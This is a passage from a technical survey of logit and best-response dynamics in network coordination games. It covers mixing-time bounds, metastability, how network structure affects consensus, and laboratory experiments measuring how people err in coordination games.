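The proof compares logit play with purely random play, which settles quickly, and shows that the two processes differ by a factor of at most exp(β_pay × ΔΦ) in the relevant quantities. The paper also constructs games whose mixing time nearly reaches the resulting bound at low noise, so no bound based on ΔΦ alone can do much better there. For a particular network, however, the bound can be far too high. On a ring of 100 players with no advantage for either strategy, ΔΦ is 100, so the bound's exponent is 100β_pay, while the true exponent is 2β_pay.

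A bound that uses the network's cutwidth χ is closer. For any network and any noise level, the mixing time is at most

2n³ × exp(χ(2+g)β_pay) × (n(1+g)β_pay + 1).

On the complete graph, the cutwidth is about n²/4, so the exponent of this bound is 0.75n²β_pay for a gain of 1, 4.5 times the barrier's exponent. The 2011 version of *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* also gives a lower bound for the complete graph. The mixing time lies between C^(βn²) and D^(βn²) for constants C and D, where β is the precision applied to total payoffs.

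On the ring with one neighbour on each side and no advantage, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of n log n:

exp(2β_pay) ≲ mixing time ≲ exp(2β_pay) × n log n.

For the upper bound, the researchers run two copies of the game that differ in one player's strategy, with the same player revising and the same random number in both. The difference disappears if that player revises, which happens with probability 1/n. It spreads if a neighbour revises and the two copies choose differently. On average, the number of differing players shrinks at each revision by a factor of

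1 − 2/(n(1 + exp(2β_pay))),

and the bound follows from the number of revisions needed to bring the difference below one player. The lower bound comes from consensus itself. When everyone plays the same strategy, a single revision changes anything with probability 1/(1 + exp(2β_pay)), so play cannot leave sooner on average.

When noise is high, mixing takes on the order of n log n single revisions if β_pay is below c/(n × δΦ) for some constant c below 1, where δΦ is the largest change in the potential that one player can cause. For 100 players who all meet one another, with a gain of 1, this condition requires an initial error rate above 49.8%, close to tossing a coin. On the complete graph, the true boundary is at a far lower error rate when neither strategy has an advantage. For a game with a payoff of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination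 Games* reports an exponential mixing time for every β above 1/n. In average-payoff units this boundary is β_avg = 2, or an initial error rate of 12%. Above that same rate, any positive gain makes a fully mixed population fast. According to Auletta and his colleagues, finding a single bound that matches the true time at both ends of the noise range is an open problem.

Low noise slows mixing only when play can get stuck. If every player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, the mixing time stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the noise. When players have two strategies each, a revising player picks the dominant one at least half the time, so everyone can reach their dominant strategy without anyone acting against their own interest. For n players, the limit is of order 2^n × n log n, and in some of these games the mixing time grows exponentially with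 n.

### Long stays before mixing

When mixing takes exponentially long, the long-run distribution poorly describes play at any realistic time. The metastability paper therefore studies distributions that describe play before mixing. A distribution is metastable if play that starts from it stays within a stated distance of it for a stated number of revisions. The pseudo-mixing time is how long play takes to get close to such a distribution from a given starting point.

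Play can stay near consensus for a long time. On any network, a revising player leaves consensus on − with probability at most exp(−β_pay × d_min), where d_min is the smallest degree. The distribution of play therefore stays within 5% of that consensus for at least 0.05 × exp(β_pay × d_min) single revisions. Play can also stay for a long time among states that are all unstable. Suppose players receive a higher payoff only when all of them agree. In almost every state of disagreement, no single switch can produce agreement, so a revising player is indifferent and chooses at random. Play leaves each state almost at once, but it can move among states of disagreement for a number of revisions that grows exponentially with the population.

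For the ring with one neighbour on each side, the paper studies noise that falls as the ring grows, with β above the order of log n. Errors are then so rare that play normally reaches consensus on + or − before the next error. This is the same regime in which a single cluster fills a short ring. If two adjacent players start on + and + has an advantage, then with high probability everyone is on + within the order of n² single revisions, or n per player. If m players start on + and no two of them are adjacent, the chance that + dies out is at most about 1/(2^m + 1), which is a third for one adopter and 3% for five. If + dies out, play stays on − until a new error spreads, which takes a time that grows faster than any power of n.

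When neither strategy has an advantage, play on the ring still reaches consensus within n⁵ single revisions with high probability. The probability that the consensus is on + depends almost entirely on how many players started on +, and hardly at all on whether they were clustered or spread out.

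## How many must agree, and where play begins

With a payoff gain of 1 and an initial error rate of 5%, half the players on a random graph of degree four adopt + within 18 revisions each, however large the graph. Under the same conditions, a population of 10,000 needs more than 35 billion revisions per player on average before all of them are on + at the same moment.

### Full consensus at fixed noise

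If the odds against an initial error are R to 1, the odds against an error by a player whose neighbours all play + are R^(1+g) to 1. With an initial error rate of 5%, R is 19, and a gain of 1 makes the odds 361 to 1, so the player picks − in 0.28% of revisions. No network lowers this rate, because a player with fewer neighbours on + picks − more often.

If errors were independent, all n players would be on + a fraction 0.9972^n of the time. On a regular network the true fraction is slightly lower, because one player's error makes a neighbour's error more likely. The last column below gives the initial error rate at which everyone would be on + half the time.

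| Players | On − at a typical moment | Share of time with everyone on + | Error rate for half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 76% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 6% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 28 | about 10^−12 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,800 | below 10^−1000 | 0.08% |

Among 1,000 players, full agreement occurs about once every six revisions per player and lasts for about a third of a revision. Among 10,000, it first occurs after the 35 billion revisions mentioned above. At a fixed error rate, the time to full consensus therefore grows exponentially with the population on every network, including the ring, regardless of how a new strategy spreads. In this example, each additional 361 players multiply the time by about e.

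Full consensus is a fair target only if errors become rarer as the population grows. For everyone to be on + at least half the time, n/R^(1+g) must be at most about 0.69, so

ln R ≥ ln(1.44n)/(1+g).

When payoffs add up over neighbours and everyone has d of them, the same condition is

β ≥ ln(1.44n)/(2d(1+h)).

Precision has to rise with the logarithm of the population size. Under uniform errors, the error rate has to fall in proportion to 1/n, because players are just as likely to make a mistake when all their neighbours agree.

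Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, prove a matching guarantee for regular networks. In the notation used here, everyone is on + with long-run probability at least 1 − δ if

β ≥ ln(n/ln(1/(1−δ)))/(2hd),

up to a correction that vanishes in large populations. Their proof ignores the energy of the links between players who disagree and keeps only the bias, which amounts to giving every player evenly split neighbours. For a probability of one half and a gain of 1, the guarantee therefore asks for four times the precision in the condition above. Both formulas have the same shape, with the logarithm of the population divided by the degree.

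This requirement conflicts with the results showing that every network is fast, which need the error rate to stay above some fixed level. With a gain of 1, a fully mixed population is fast only when the initial error rate is above about 4%, and at 4% everyone is on + at least half the time only in populations of up to 400. A larger gain removes the conflict. With a gain of 3 and an error rate of 2%, a fully mixed population is fast, and the odds against a player abandoning a unanimous + are 49^4 to one, or almost six million to one. Full consensus is then a reasonable target for up to four million players.

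### What a weaker target changes

As noise vanishes on a fixed network, requiring less than unanimity often leaves the exponent of the consensus time unchanged, because the energy peaks early on the way to consensus. On the complete graph with a gain of 1, it peaks when a third of the players are on +, so the exponent is the same whether the target is a third, half or all of the players. A 20% target still requires 84% of the full climb in energy, and a 10% target about half.

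Waits on expanders also remain exponential if a small share of players may stay on −. In Montanari and Saberi's classification, this weaker target changes only the lower bound for small worlds with mostly short links. It matters when the slowest players are a small minority, such as the last pockets in those small worlds or the ten mutually linked players attached to a ring of 1,000. If those ten may stay on −, the barrier falls from 10.7 to 1.3.

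At fixed noise, the bounds vary more smoothly with the target share of players, and they grow as the target approaches the share at which play settles. For a gain of 2 and an error rate of 5%, Kreindler and Young's bound for regular networks rises from 52 revisions for half the players to about 4,200 for 99%. The bound for 99% is so high mostly because of the method used to derive it, since on very large regular networks the copying process of Arieli and colleagues reaches 99% in about 130 revisions.

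### Reaching agreement and keeping it

In a star, one central player is everyone else's only neighbour. If the centre adopts +, that alone produces the degree-weighted majority that Kreindler and Young use in their bound for irregular networks. The other players soon adopt + too, but they soon abandon it if the centre does.

For a large star, Arieli and colleagues bound the expected time until a share q of all players adopts. Let r(x) be the response function, so that r(0) is the initial error rate, and write m for r(1)/(r(1) − q). The bound is

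m × (1/r(0) + ln m).

The formula holds for any increasing response function, including those for which the general bound fails. With a gain of 1 and an initial error rate of only 0.1%, it gives about 2,000 revisions per player to reach half the population, regardless of the star's size. In practice, a large population in which everyone meets everyone would never reach half.

The centre tries + by mistake once in 1,000 revisions. While it stays on +, every outer player who revises sees unanimous support for + and nearly always adopts it. After 0.7 units of time, half of the outer players have revised, and there is an even chance that the centre has not yet revised again. So two attempts are enough on average.

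The same mechanism can also undo adoption. At an error rate of 5%, the centre picks − about once in 362 revisions even when everyone else is on +, and the outer players then begin to drop +. From full adoption, the star loses half its adopters roughly every 700 revisions per player. Arieli and colleagues prove that the expected time to such a loss has an upper limit that doesn't depend on population size.

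These losses are usually short. The centre tends to return to +, and the star has a majority on + about 99% of the time. It would therefore pass Young's test of persistence, which is based on the probability of high adoption at each later moment, but fail a test that requires uninterrupted high adoption.

The quick start depends on the average-payoff rule. Under the total-payoff rule, the centre of a large star almost never errs, so enough outer players must err first to meet the centre's threshold. The energy barrier is about n(1−h)²/2, or 2n/9 with a gain of 1, and the wait at low noise grows exponentially with the population.

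Arieli and colleagues show that on regular networks, the time for adoption to fall from a share q to a lower share q′ grows exponentially with n, provided both are below the share p at which their copying process settles. Copying adds and removes adopters equally often, because each link between an adopter and a non-adopter can carry a strategy in either direction. The coin tosses in the process add more adopters than they remove whenever adoption is below p. Below p, the number of adopters is therefore a random walk with an upward drift, and a long fall against the drift is exponentially unlikely. With a gain of 2 and an error rate of 5%, the guaranteed minimum time to fall from 90% to 50% grows by a factor of about e for every 700 additional players. Real play has at least as many adopters as the copying process, so it takes at least as long to fall. The result applies to both rings and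 random regular graphs.

### More links, better long-run agreement, slower arrival

Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate*, study how often everyone agrees in the long run among logit players whose payoffs add up over neighbours. They show that adding any link raises the long-run probability that everyone plays +. A new link makes the states in which both its ends play + more probable relative to all other states. Whichever link is added, consensus on + is one of these states, and they make up only a quarter of all states.

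Wang and colleagues apply this to regular networks and show that the probability also rises when every player gets one new link, or two if the number of players is odd. The effect can be large. The next table fixes the gain at 1 and β at 0.55 and varies only the number of neighbours. The last column uses the critical bias for random regular graphs from the discussion of noise levels.

| Neighbours each | Initial error rate | Everyone on +, 1,000 players | Everyone on +, 10,000 players | Mixing on a large random regular graph |
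|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 6% of the time | almost never | fast |
| 6 | 1.2% | 86% | 23% | fast |
| 8 | 0.28% | 99% | 93% | exponentially slow |

Extra links help here because players with more neighbours err less often, but this also makes the population slower to leave −. Both effects matter when designing networks of robots or sensors, the intended application of these papers. Under the average-payoff rule, most of the gain disappears because extra neighbours no longer reduce the error rate. However many links they have, 1,000 players cannot all be on + for more than 6% of the time.

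Zhang and Vasconcelos also claim that, for a fixed number of links, the long-run probability of full agreement is highest when everyone has the same number of neighbours. The weight of consensus on + depends only on the number of links, so the best network is the one where the other states have the least total weight. They show that the average potential over all states is the same for any two networks with equally many links, and that its variance is lowest when degrees are equal. They conclude that the total weight, which is a sum of exponentials, is also lowest then. This inference is not valid in general. For example, the numbers 2, −1 and −1 have the same average as 1.2, 1.2 and −2.4 and a smaller variance, but the sum of their exponentials is larger.

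The claim itself also fails in some cases. Suppose ten players have three neighbours each and form two groups of five with a single link between them, and the gain is 0.1. If one whole group switches to −, only one link joins players who disagree, and the energy is 3.4 above that of consensus on +. The 15 links can be rearranged so that one player has two neighbours, another has four, and every group has at least two links to the rest. Any state with only some players on − then has energy at least 4.2 above that of consensus on +. When errors are rare, this network therefore spends more time in full agreement than the one where everyone has three neighbours.

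Wang and colleagues simulated 20 players with 100 links and a threshold of 45%, and the regular network did better than all 100 random irregular ones, but their claim is narrower. They show that regular networks are best when β is small and, using a normal approximation to the potential, when the population is large. At moderate β, they show only that regular networks maximise a lower bound on the probability.

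### Starting from a mixture

The waiting times in earlier sections mostly start from consensus on −. That suits an innovation nobody has yet tried, but not two technologies launched in the same year. When both strategies already have many users, the population may be past the hardest part of the transition before play begins.

Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis (2020), in *Best Response Dynamics on Random Graphs*, analyse play without errors. Each pair of the n players is linked with the same probability, and a fair coin decides each player's first strategy. In every round, all players switch to their best response at once, keeping their current strategy if there is a tie. If the average number of neighbours is at least a large enough constant times √n, everyone agrees within four rounds with probability close to 1, even when neither strategy has an advantage.

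With a bias, far fewer links are enough. Once the average number of neighbours exceeds a constant times log n, everyone is on + after one round. About half of each player's neighbours start on +, which is above the adoption threshold, and with that many neighbours no player's share falls below it by chance. For a gain of 1, a standard estimate of the probability of such a shortfall puts the constant near 18, or about 170 neighbours each for 10,000 players. If the same error-free players started from consensus on −, they would never switch, and with rare errors they would take exponentially long to switch.

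On sparser graphs a few players hold out. As long as the average number of neighbours grows with the population, however slowly, all but a small share of players agree within about log n rounds. Full agreement is harder, and Chellig and colleagues find exactly where it begins. Sparse random graphs contain some players with no links at all, so the result is for the largest connected part of the network. For gains of up to 1, this part almost certainly reaches consensus on + if the average number of neighbours is well above

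(1/3) × ln n + ln ln n,

and almost certainly fails to if it is well below. For a million players the formula gives about 7, half of what it takes to connect the whole graph.

The holdouts are small stars, in which a central player has three neighbours and two of them have no other links. If the central player and those two neighbours all start on −, the central player never has more than a third of its neighbours on +, which is not enough to make it switch when the gain is at most 1. The two neighbours copy it, so the star stays on − for good. In a million players with an average of five neighbours, there are about 19 such stars, and each has a one-in-eight chance of starting entirely on −. With an average of eight neighbours, the expected number of stars is 0.01. A little noise removes this obstacle. With a gain of 0.5 and β = 1, the central player picks + in 31% of revisions, which makes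 + the best response for the two neighbours that depend on it.

### Stable mixtures

Many networks have states in which both strategies are in use and nobody gains by switching alone. Montanari and Saberi remark that the number of such equilibria can be exponential in the size of the network. For example, 10,000 players could be split into 1,000 groups of ten, with every pair within a group linked and the groups joined in a ring by one link between neighboring groups. With a gain of 1, each group can be on + or − regardless of the others, so this network has 2^1000 equilibria.

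In *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation*, McAlister and Fefferman (2024) studied games with any number of equally good strategies. On the complete graph, only consensus is stable. If two strategies were in use, a player using the less popular one (or either one, if they were tied) would have more neighbors using the other strategy than their own. A network with two sides, where each player is linked to everyone on the other side, has a mixed equilibrium with m strategies only if m divides the size of both sides. Two strategies can therefore coexist on sides of 4 and 6, but not on sides of 4 and 7.

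They also checked every connected network of up to seven players by computer. Fewer than half of the six-player networks have consensus as their only equilibrium. They conjecture that networks with this property become vanishingly rare among large random graphs. The conjecture is compatible with consensus in four rounds on dense random graphs, since a mixed equilibrium can exist without play from a random start reaching it.

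*Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (McAlister, 2026) describes two-strategy equilibria geometrically for planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links. It uses a border that crosses every link between players who disagree. When neither strategy has an advantage, the border's length, meaning the number of links it crosses, measures the energy. A state is then an equilibrium exactly when moving the border to the other side of a single player cannot shorten it. Error-free best responses make such moves wherever they shorten the border.

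McAlister compares the border between players using different strategies to a rubber band stretched round a solid. If four players sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, a band separating any two from the other two slips off, because each player has two of three neighbours on the other side. If eight players sit at the corners of a cube, a band round the middle stays, because each player has only one neighbour across it. A single error from noise can dislodge the band on the cube, because it lengthens the border from four links to five and gives two more players a reason to switch. A payoff gain above 1 dislodges the band without any error, since one neighbour out of three playing + is then enough to make a player switch to +.

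If all players revise at once, the border may never settle. In one of McAlister's examples, it ends up alternating forever between two positions, neither of which is an equilibrium. This cannot happen when players revise one at a time, because every switch makes the border shorter.

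## How people err in experiments

A large population may adopt + within a few dozen revisions per player or, in practice, never, depending on whether players' errors follow the logit rule or are uniform. Economists and sociologists have therefore measured how people err in laboratory coordination games, and a few have also varied the network.

### Whether costly errors are rarer

Mäs and Helbing (2020, *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*) placed 260 people in 13 circular networks of 20. Everyone had four neighbours and chose red or blue simultaneously in each of 150 rounds. Players earned 1 unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour. Half the players also earned a bonus for choosing red and the other half for choosing blue, worth 1 unit in some groups and 3 in others. Players saw their neighbours' last choices but did not know the network, the other players' bonuses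 or the number of rounds. In 96% of decisions, they chose the best response to the previous round.

The other 4% depended on cost. A logit curve fits the decisions with a precision of 1.5, applied directly to payoffs, which implies these error rates:

| Payoff lost by the error | Logit rule at precision 1.5 | Uniform errors at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 4% |

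Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, analysed individual decisions in more detail and confirmed that people err less often when an error would lose them more. They also found that some people err more than others, and that error rates vary with recent payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error. They saw little sign that errors cluster in time or among neighbours.

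In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016), 12 groups of 20 students in Hong Kong played for 200 rounds, with each student playing everyone else in the group. Each group had two camps that preferred different actions. Players erred in 7.6% of decisions overall, and less often as the session went on.

Players erred more often when the best response was not their favourite action. In the groups with camps of 11 and 9, when the larger camp's favourite action was the best response for everyone, members of that camp erred 2% of the time and members of the other camp 21%. Players also erred about half the time in the round after an error, compared with 3% to 4% of the time after a best response. In exit surveys, some players said they had deviated to show others that they were unhappy with the current outcome.

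In Lim and Neary's regressions, errors became rarer as the payoff of the best reply rose, but the payoff of the wrong choice made no difference. The logit rule requires both effects, and none of the 12 sessions showed both. This is weaker evidence against logit than it appears, because as more of the other players choose the best reply, its payoff rises and the payoff of the alternative falls in fixed proportion. No regression can separate the two effects within a group of players who share the same preferences and the same best reply. Comparisons between groups can, but the groups also have different preferences. A rule in which errors depend on the payoff lost by making them would also produce an error rate that falls as the best reply's payoff rises.

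Neither experiment supports a constant error rate. Their results on runs of errors differ, perhaps because players saw different information. Lim and Neary's players knew the payoffs and saw the totals for the whole group, so a protest could reach everyone. Mäs and Helbing's players saw only four neighbours, although a few of them also kept choosing their favourite colour for several rounds against their own interest.

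A new strategy should take hold sooner when players repeat their errors. An error that a player repeats about half the time lasts about two rounds, which gives neighbours longer to follow. The direction of errors can speed up or slow down the change. If people err mostly toward the outcome they would like, a population leaves a convention it dislikes sooner than the logit rule implies. A risk-dominant convention that gives everyone a lower payoff would then be harder to establish and easier to lose.

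These data cannot show whether errors depend on total or average payoff. In Mäs and Helbing's experiment, every player had four neighbours. In Lim and Neary's, every player had 19 opponents and earned the average payoff against them. To tell the two possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to vary the number of neighbours while keeping the payoff per match the same.

The error rate may not be a fixed trait of the players. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinate more often when the experimenter draws the payoffs from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise, or imprecision in how people process the payoffs. A precision measured in one game may therefore not apply to a game with different stakes.

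### Whether errors move whole groups

In the first of their two studies, Mäs and Helbing tested whether rare errors change what a group ends up doing. Players who earned a bonus for one colour alternated around a ring with players who earned a bonus for the other, and each player was linked to the two nearest on each side. If everyone starts on their favourite colour, each player has two neighbours on each colour. The bonus then makes keeping their favourite the best response, so without errors the group never agrees.

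With a bonus of 1, two errors are enough to turn a blue ring red. Suppose two blue players, two places apart, switch to red by mistake. Each then has three red neighbours and stays red. The next blue player on either side also has three red neighbours and switches, and this continues around the ring. In simulations with the fitted logit rule, groups typically agreed within 20 rounds. All three laboratory groups quickly agreed on one colour and stayed with it.

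With a bonus of 3, the same two players return to blue at once. All three groups in this condition stayed mixed for all 150 rounds, again as in the simulations. The experiment supports Ellison's explanation of fast consensus on rings. Because it used only one group size, it does not show how consensus time depends on population size.

### Experiments that varied the network

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, compared networks in a game where the risk-dominant strategy, +, pays less than − when both players choose the same strategy. Two neighbours on + earn 80 each, and two on − earn 90 each. If they choose differently, the one on + earns 60 and the one on − earns 10. In the notation used here, the payoff gain g is 4/3 and the adoption threshold is 30%. Eight independent groups played 20 rounds on each network.

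| Network | Players | Neighbours each | Energy barrier to + |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Circle | 8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Circle | 16 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Square grid with opposite edges joined | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |

In the first two networks, one neighbour on + is enough to make + the better reply, and the barriers are equal. Yet players on the circle chose − less often than players in closed groups. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998), seven of eight closed groups settled on the payoff-dominant strategy within a few rounds, while all eight circles ended on the risk-dominant one. Myopic best response does not explain this difference. Players in a group of three may realise that their choice affects what both others do next, and so keep to the more profitable strategy.

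On the two 16-player networks, players on the grid chose + more often than players on the circle, although the barrier is slightly lower on the circle. Whether circle players had two neighbours or four made no difference in the long run. These results do not contradict the barrier formula, because it describes how long a population takes to leave consensus on −, whereas these players could choose either strategy in the first round and played only 20 rounds.

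Other experiments give a similarly mixed picture of networks:

- Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, found that people tended toward the payoff-dominant strategy on all three kinds of network, and significantly more often on small-world networks. The long-run theory selects the risk-dominant strategy on each of them.
- Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, compared a highly clustered network with a random one. In simulations, the clustered network reached the efficient outcome more often, but human players did not. The simulations matched the laboratory results once the researchers replaced pure best response with the rule their subjects actually used.
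- *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games* (2019) covers 240 people playing a game in which neighbours preferred different outcomes. The less random the network, the better computational models predicted behaviour.

Michael Kearns and co-authors studied biased voting in 2009 and paid people only if the whole network agreed. A single holdout cost everyone the full reward, whereas in a coordination game a player can earn well when only their neighbors agree. Fast agreement in that experiment is therefore not evidence that the coordination game reaches consensus quickly. Arieli and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli as consistent with the idea that small, close-knit groups speed adoption.

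The groups of 20 or fewer described above are too small, and the sessions too short, to test whether the wait grows exponentially with group size. Suppose everyone plays everyone, the payoff gain is 1, and players err independently at Lim and Neary's average rate of 7.6%. A group of 20 leaves − when at least seven players err in the same round, which happens about once in 2,100 rounds. A group of 40 needs at least 14 simultaneous errors, which happen about once in 1.3 million rounds. A session of 200 rounds would usually show no change in either group.

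Lim and Neary saw their groups move between outcomes 5 to 27 times per session. But their game had an intermediate outcome in which each camp played its own favourite. With camps of 11 and 9, three errors in the larger camp in the same round are enough to move the group out of that outcome, and at a 7.6% error rate this happens about once in 22 rounds.

### When players revise at the same time

Most of the theory has players revise one at a time. In the second study, Mäs and Helbing showed how players can keep switching back and forth when everyone moves at once. They rearranged the links so that all four of a player's neighbours had the opposite bonus. If everyone starts on their favourite colour, every player sees four neighbours on the other colour and switches. In the next round, everyone switches back for the same reason.

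With a bonus of 1, best-response players flip in this way forever, and players following the fitted logit rule keep flipping for all 150 rounds. All three groups of real people instead quickly agreed on one colour, presumably because players noticed that their neighbours' last choices did not reliably predict their next ones. With a bonus of 3, all four groups also stopped flipping early and agreed faster than in the simulations, although one group's agreement later broke down.

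Players can flip between strategies endlessly even when not everyone moves in every round. In *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, Penna and Viennot (2016) studied players who each act with probability p per round, make no errors and have no reason to favour either strategy. They measured the time until nobody wants to switch, at which point the players may have reached a stable mixture of strategies instead of consensus.

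Their proof tracks the number of links whose ends disagree, which falls by at least one whenever a player switches alone, as on McAlister's planar networks. It may not fall if a disagreeing neighbour switches in the same round, because the two then still disagree. If every player has at most Δ neighbours and p is below 1/Δ, fewer than one such neighbour acts on average. The expected number of disagreements then falls in every round in which someone wants to switch. If p is at most (1 − ε)/Δ, the expected time is at most of order

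m₀/(pε) rounds,

where m₀ is the number of disagreeing links at the start. Each player acts about p times per round, so this is of order m₀/ε revisions per player.

When players act more often, consensus can take exponentially long. Take a network with two sides of n players, where everyone is linked to everyone on the other side, and suppose each player updates with probability p = 1/2 in each round. At the start, two thirds of the left side play + and two thirds of the right side play −. Every player on the left sees a majority on −, and every player on the right sees a majority on +. About half of the + players on the left switch, leaving a third on +, and the right side changes in the same way. The two sides have now swapped roles, and the cycle repeats. Only a large random deviation from these proportions can end it, and for any fixed p the expected time to consensus grows exponentially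 with n.

The wait remains exponential in a power of n even if p shrinks as the population grows, as long as p shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/3). Penna and Viennot leave open what happens between that rate and 1/n. Players can also avoid the problem by announcing when they want to switch, then each acting with a probability inversely proportional to the number of disagreeing neighbours who also want to switch. The bound then no longer depends on Δ.

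### Errors chosen by an adversary

Random errors mostly cancel out, but Bai and Sun (2026), in *The price of uncertainty for social consensus*, studied how much damage small errors can do when an adversary chooses them. In their model, players want to match the majority of their neighbours, and neither strategy has an advantage. The adversary decides who moves next and can make a player misjudge the ratio of neighbours playing each strategy by a factor of up to 1 + ε.

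Bai and Sun proved that the number of disagreeing links can grow by a factor of order ε²n², and no more, if ε is at least of order n^(−1/4). Earlier work had placed the maximum factor between ε³n² and εn². The worst-case network consists of layers, each slightly larger than the one before, with every player linked to everyone in the adjacent layers. When one layer has switched, players in the next see almost as many neighbours on the new strategy as on the old one, so a small miscount makes them switch too. Their links to the larger layer beyond then disagree. Repeated waves of switching turn about 1/ε disagreeing links into a number of order εn².

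The result concerns the amount of disagreement, not the time to consensus, but it means that a population close to agreement might not stay there. Near consensus on +, a payoff advantage g larger than the possible miscount ε prevents this. A player then abandons + only when more than half their neighbours actually play −, and each such switch removes at least one disagreeing link. If m₀ links disagree at the start, at most m₀ further players can ever switch to −, whatever the adversary does.

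### An experiment that would separate the views

A decisive experiment would give everyone the same number of neighbours on two networks with very different expansion, and would measure the error rates. If everyone has four neighbours, a match on − pays 1 unit, and players err as they did in Mäs and Helbing's experiment, a player surrounded by − tries + about once in 400 revisions. At this precision, the border between fast and exponentially slow change in the averaged model of random graphs is at a payoff gain of about 0.74.

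A gain of 0.25 is well below that border. At that gain, every 26 players added to the random graph multiply the wait by about ten, so 100 players would wait roughly 85 times as long as 50. On a ring where each player has two neighbours on each side, clusters of + can start anywhere and spread, and half the players should be on + after roughly 100 to 150 revisions each, even in a very large population. Mäs and Helbing ran 150 rounds in less than an hour, so a two-hour session would usually be long enough for the ring, but a random graph of 100 players would almost certainly still be on − at the end.

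The groups would first have to settle on −, for example while − pays more. The experimenter would then raise the payoff of +. Players would revise their choices one at a time in random order, to rule out flipping, and would see only their neighbours' choices.

Four comparisons would then test the competing explanations:

| Comparison | What each explanation implies |
|---|---|
| Ring and random graph, 100 players each, g = 0.25 | Similar waits if only the number of neighbours matters, a far longer wait on the random graph if expansion matters |
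| Random graphs of 50 and 100 players, g = 0.25 | Similar waits if the barrier does not grow with the population, about 85 times longer for 100 players if it does |
| The same networks with g = 1 | Fast change on both if a large enough gain outweighs the network at this noise level |
| Four and eight neighbours, same payoff per match | An initial error rate that stays near 0.25% under the average-payoff rule and falls to about 0.0006% under the total-payoff rule |

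Recording every decision would also show whether errors come in runs or favor the strategy people prefer. If they do either, the waits on both networks should be shorter than these estimates, and the experimenter could recalculate the estimates from the measured errors before comparing the networks.
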